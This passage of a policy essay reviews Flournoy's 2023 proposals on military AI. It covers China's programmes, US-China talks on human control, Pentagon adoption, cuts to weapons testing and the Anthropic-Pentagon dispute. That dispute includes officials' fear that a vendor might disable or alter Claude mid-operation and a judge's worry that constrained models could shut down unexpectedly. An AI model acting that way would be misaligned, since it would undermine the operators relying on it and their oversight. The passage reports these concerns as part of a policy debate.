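Flournoy and Scharre agree on much of the remedy. Flournoy writes that the consequences of racing ahead without precautions would be unacceptable, and Scharre endorses the recommendations of a 2020 study on testing military AI that she led with Avril Haines. They differ in emphasis. Scharre wants officials to avoid talk of an arms race because it may encourage other countries to cut corners. He also wants them to spend visibly on testing to show rivals that America values safe systems. Flournoy's warning that the United States "cannot afford to fall behind" could add to the pressure he describes.

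### What China has fielded

China is plainly trying to adopt AI for military use. According to the Belfer Center, in 2020 it formally made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, part of its plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035. Researchers at CSET found more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many private firms and universities also won contracts, which suggests that China is putting its policy of civil-military fusion into practice.

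China has shown some of this technology in public. Reuters reported that in February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that runs on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and can drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used DeepSeek to generate military simulations. At an exercise in 2025 the army showed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, according to Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute in 2026. A September 2025 parade in Beijing included very large undersea drones and uncrewed aircraft designed to fly with crewed fighters.

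Showing a machine in a parade does not prove that it works or that units know how to use it. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and nothing on public record compares with the American military's use of Maven in Iran. A 2024 CSET study of 59 articles by Chinese defence experts found that many of the experts worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and AI that commanders could not trust. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Political purges have also disrupted the high command, and in October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces.

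Flournoy's claim about ethical limits is harder to judge. China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's detailed principles for military AI, though it has presented a position paper at the United Nations that calls in general terms for safety and human control. Since 2018 it has also said it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which on paper is stricter than American policy. But China defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. To count, a weapon must act without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the ban would still allow countries to develop one.

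America's record on international limits is not obviously better than China's. Quaranto writes that more than 120 countries have endorsed the goal of a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States is among a small group that considers even discussing one premature or unnecessary. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in Spain endorsed a declaration in February 2026, but neither the United States nor China did.

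The evidence supports Flournoy's claim that China is investing heavily in the same uses of AI as the United States. It doesn't show that China is ahead, or that weaker ethical limits have helped it. If China does test its systems less, it may field them sooner, but they are also more likely to fail.

### Global norms and how to enforce them

Flournoy wants international rules as well as faster adoption. She calls a 2021 agreement on AI ethics among 193 countries a "valuable first step" and says it includes a principle that countries must guarantee human oversight of all AI. The agreement, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is a weaker foundation than her description suggests. It is not legally binding, and its policy chapters cover areas such as education, health and the environment, but not defence. In the passage most relevant to war, the *Recommendation*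 states that, as a rule, people should not leave life and death decisions to AI.

The United States was not one of the 193 either. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023, three months before the essay appeared. In 2025 it announced it would leave again at the end of December 2026. According to the Belfer Center, there is still no global agreement that regulates military AI, only several overlapping sets of voluntary principles.

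Flournoy proposes that countries which agree on norms should threaten violators with sanctions, expulsion from international bodies, prosecution and, in extreme cases, military action. Her precedent is the 2014 American indictment of five Chinese military hackers, none of whom has stood trial in the United States. The charges may still have helped, since Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed in 2015 not to support hacking to steal commercial secrets. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise.

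Punishing misuse of military AI would be harder. Investigators can trace a theft to particular computers, but proving that an army had broken a rule about human judgment would require knowing what its software did and what its officers decided. Threats of force would also have little legitimacy against a country that had never accepted the rule.

### Talks with Beijing

Flournoy's model for dealing with adversaries is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow found ways to discuss nuclear weapons. Those talks produced emergency communications and limits on missiles. Each side could check the limits by counting launchers from space, but counting doesn't work for AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that a country can measure its rival's ships and tanks but has no easy way to know whose swarming software is better. So far the United States and China have produced only promises about conduct and channels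 for emergencies, which are easier to agree on.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was political and provided no way to check compliance, but it covered the use of AI in which mistakes would be most dangerous.

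The United States and China made their next written commitments when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither passage on AI mentions weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

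Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that trade officials had held the first session of the dialogue shortly before the visit, as part of economic talks. Trade officials may be able to arrange warnings about dangerous commercial models, but rules for armed forces would require the armed forces to take part in the talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but Voice of America found no mention of one in the written statements released after the talks. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries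 should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. How strict it is depends on what "involved" means. If a person must approve each attack, the agreement is stricter than the Pentagon's own directive, which doesn't require this. If a person only has to switch the weapon on, the agreement would rule out very little that either military is known to be building.

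## What did it ask the Pentagon to do, and what has been done?

The Pentagon has carried out many of Flournoy's proposals for adopting AI faster, though often in a different form. It has done much less about safeguards, and in 2025 and 2026 it weakened some it already had. Nothing suggests that officials were working from her essay, and other people had proposed many of the same reforms.

### Faster adoption

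Flournoy first asked for infrastructure that the whole department could share: cloud services, data standards, secure software and tools for testing AI. She wanted developers to be able to build and check new systems quickly. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, gave its fullest response in a strategy issued on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised more computing power and gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over catalogues of its data. A memo had already required these catalogues in May 2021. Under the new strategy, an office that refuses a request for data must justify the refusal within a week.

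In December 2025 the Pentagon also launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon has therefore made good progress on sharing data and access to models. It has done less to support testing, and Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove.

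Much of this work falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to drive the adoption of AI. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The new name follows an executive order that requires agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The legal definition is the same, and the office's programmes continue.

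Flournoy's proposals on staff have fared worst. She wanted a digital corps modelled on the Army Medical Corps. The nearest equivalent is a career field for AI officers that the Army announced in December 2025, and it covers only that service. She also wanted a digital service academy, where students would get a free college education in return for at least five years in government. Congress had created a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" ten months before her essay, but it is a scholarship scheme at existing universities. The part-time reserve of technologists she proposed exists only on a very small scale. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four senior technologists, including executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as reserve officers.

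Hegseth's strategy orders the Pentagon to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. But the Pentagon shed about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness, as Lyskawa (2026) reported in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*.

The government has moved the other way on immigration. Flournoy complained that in the 2023 lottery for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, officials selected only 110,791 of 758,994 eligible registrations, or less than 15 per cent. That was the first round. A second round that summer raised the total to 188,400, about a quarter, and more than half of the registrations were for people entered by more than one employer. Her point that the country turns away many skilled applicants still holds. In September 2025 President Trump made it harder to hire them by imposing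 a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions.

Her advice on buying has had more success. The Pentagon often spends years writing detailed specifications, an approach that suits submarines better than software. She wanted officials to describe the problem, set common standards and let companies compete to solve it, with feedback from the eventual users. In March 2025 Hegseth made this kind of purchase the default for software. His 2026 strategy adds field experiments with feedback "within days not years", and requires systems built from parts that another supplier can replace. Flournoy's corps of specialist buyers, the "Green Berets of the acquisition force", does not exist on the scale she wanted. Since 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has trained a few officials a year in this work through a fellowship, rather than the career path she had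 asked for.

Flournoy also wanted Congress to let the Pentagon move money from failing AI projects to promising ones, provided it notified lawmakers. Hegseth's strategy relies on money from the 2025 tax and spending law and on a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" of funds held back from other budgets. This gives officials some of the flexibility she wanted, but a one-off spending law gives them no lasting power to move money.

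Her last request was for bridge funding, through the CDAO, to carry projects across the "valley of death" between a successful prototype and a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon has paid for early production of new technology since 2022, but through a separate programme, not the CDAO.

### Safeguards

Flournoy's safeguards would turn several of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles into conditions for buying AI. The principles call for auditable data and methods, so she asked that vendors disclose where their training data came from. They also call for reliable systems, so she asked for stronger testing and more safety research. She wanted the Pentagon to say openly how it will and will not use AI, and to consider holding vendors to strict security standards.

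Her ideas about testing come largely from *Building Trust through Testing*, a 2020 report she wrote with Gabrielle Chefitz and Avril Haines, who soon became director of national intelligence. Flournoy's consultancy, WestExec, published it. The Pentagon's testing system developed around hardware, which engineers finish and then check against fixed requirements. The report recommended testing machine learning software throughout its life instead, with more demanding tests where failure would do more harm. It also recommended testing people and machines together, since an operator who trusts a good system too much can still cause a disaster.

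Of the safeguards the article called for, security has advanced the most. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's current leadership has given the other safeguards little support. Hegseth's public strategy neither requires vendors to disclose their training data nor commits money to safety research. It requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", and the public can learn from that phrase only that the Pentagon intends to obey the law.

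Flournoy's demand for explainable models was unrealistic as she wrote it. She wanted the behaviour of every model the Pentagon adopts to be "fully understood by its users and developers". The standard in the 2020 principles was only an "appropriate understanding". Nobody fully understood a large language model in 2023, and nobody does in 2026. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can now identify what many parts of a network respond to and trace some of the steps behind an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers wrote that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The methods have improved since, but researchers are still far from being able to predict everything a model will do.

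Applied literally, Flournoy's rule would exclude every language model the Pentagon uses. She softened it by adding that it should not stifle innovation, and proposed to meet it through better testing. But testing shows how often a model fails under given conditions, and usually can't show why. A workable rule would be closer to the 2020 wording than to hers. It would require testers to measure a model's errors in conditions like those of its real use, and operators to know when not to rely on it.

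### Is AI forbidden in nuclear command?

Flournoy writes that the Pentagon has "forbidden the use of AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems" and has urged other nuclear powers to do the same. The first claim is wrong. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the policy in force when she wrote, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That policy prevents a machine from ordering a launch but allows AI elsewhere in the system.

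Nuclear command and control already uses AI. The network has more than 200 components, and simpler forms of AI help run some of them, such as early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. General Anthony Cotton, when he led US Strategic Command, wanted more AI in the network, provided a human decision stayed in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quotes him as arguing that AI could give leaders more "decision space". Flournoy's own example of software that helps Strategic Command track nuclear-armed missiles is also hard to reconcile with a ban.

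Congress took a similar position in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 states that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require positive human action, according to the summary in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* from AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section is headed "Sense of Congress", which usually means that it expresses an opinion and is not binding. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

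The difference matters because a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. If AI helped produce the warning, a person would still decide how to respond, but a false alarm could mislead them.

### Testing cuts and the "AI-first" strategy

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In a memo quoted by Military Times (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

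The office had 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Staff told the auditors they had to take on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that the loss of expertise made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

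The office's oversight is weakest for the Pentagon's fastest programmes. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, Military Times (2026) reported, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The auditors did not examine AI separately or identify a faulty AI system that had escaped detection. Flournoy wanted more testers who understood AI, but the Pentagon now has fewer independent testers overall.

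The January 2026 strategy set out to make the Pentagon an "AI-first" force. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not in statute. The 2020 ethical principles are department policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive those too.

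Hegseth kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he rejected models tuned to a social ideology and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He also ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy.

There are good reasons to move this quickly. Newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, and soldiers who try a tool in an exercise can find faults that a laboratory would miss. Flournoy also wanted users to help shape the tools. But 30 days leaves little time to test a model that can do thousands of different jobs. Hegseth adopted much of Flournoy's case for speed without her condition that any AI involved in using force meet very strict standards of safety and reliability.

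### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a threat. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

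That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, under powers Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might instead compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still connected to the Pentagon's targeting software.

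Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have very serious consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a "lawful use" limit would not protect Americans. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds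 to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected to a vendor supplying a critical system while it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

The argument about vetoes is stronger than the argument about sabotage, since few people would want a company's executives to approve strikes one by one. There is less evidence for the fear of sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into a later version, and monthly updates would give it more chances, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it.

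The two courts that have ruled disagree, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

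On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so the objection would apply to any replacement.

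The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's record suggests that it will probably agree to do so, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

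Flournoy expected the Pentagon to impose limits on its vendors, and did not discuss what should happen if a vendor wanted stricter limits than the Pentagon did. Her essay offers some support to both Anthropic and the Pentagon. She warned against using AI in situations it had not been tested enough for, which was Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. But she trusted the Pentagon to decide, through its own rules and testers, when AI had been tested enough. That trust is easier to defend when the rules are secure and the testers have enough staff.

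### Would a battlefield failure end the use of AI?

Flournoy predicted that soldiers and lawmakers would turn against AI after its first serious failure in battle. That prediction has not been clearly tested, because the United States has not publicly blamed a deadly mistake in war on AI.

The closest American case is the strike on the school in Minab, although officials thought human error was the more likely cause. Critics took up the issue at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even so, the Pentagon has expanded its use of the targeting software since the war.

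Lawmakers have sought rules, but Congress has not passed a ban. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to write robust safeguards into the next defence act.

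Israel's war in Gaza provides a more direct example of reported AI error. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the system was wrong in about one case in ten, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database that analysts consulted. The military did not announce a suspension, and Israel's parliament did not impose a ban.

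An older American case also counts against the prediction. In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries, which are highly automated, shot down a British jet and an American jet in Iraq, killing three airmen. The Army restricted how crews used the system but kept it in service.

Flournoy may have underestimated how easily armed forces can keep using AI after such failures. When a person approves each target, investigators can blame that person, or the data, and leave the software in use. A government at war also has strong reasons to keep a tool that its commanders find useful. Her prediction could still prove right if a failure is plainly the machine's, especially if it kills American troops. So far, though, the Pentagon's best-known ban on an AI model followed a contract dispute in which the vendor argued that its own product was not reliable enough.
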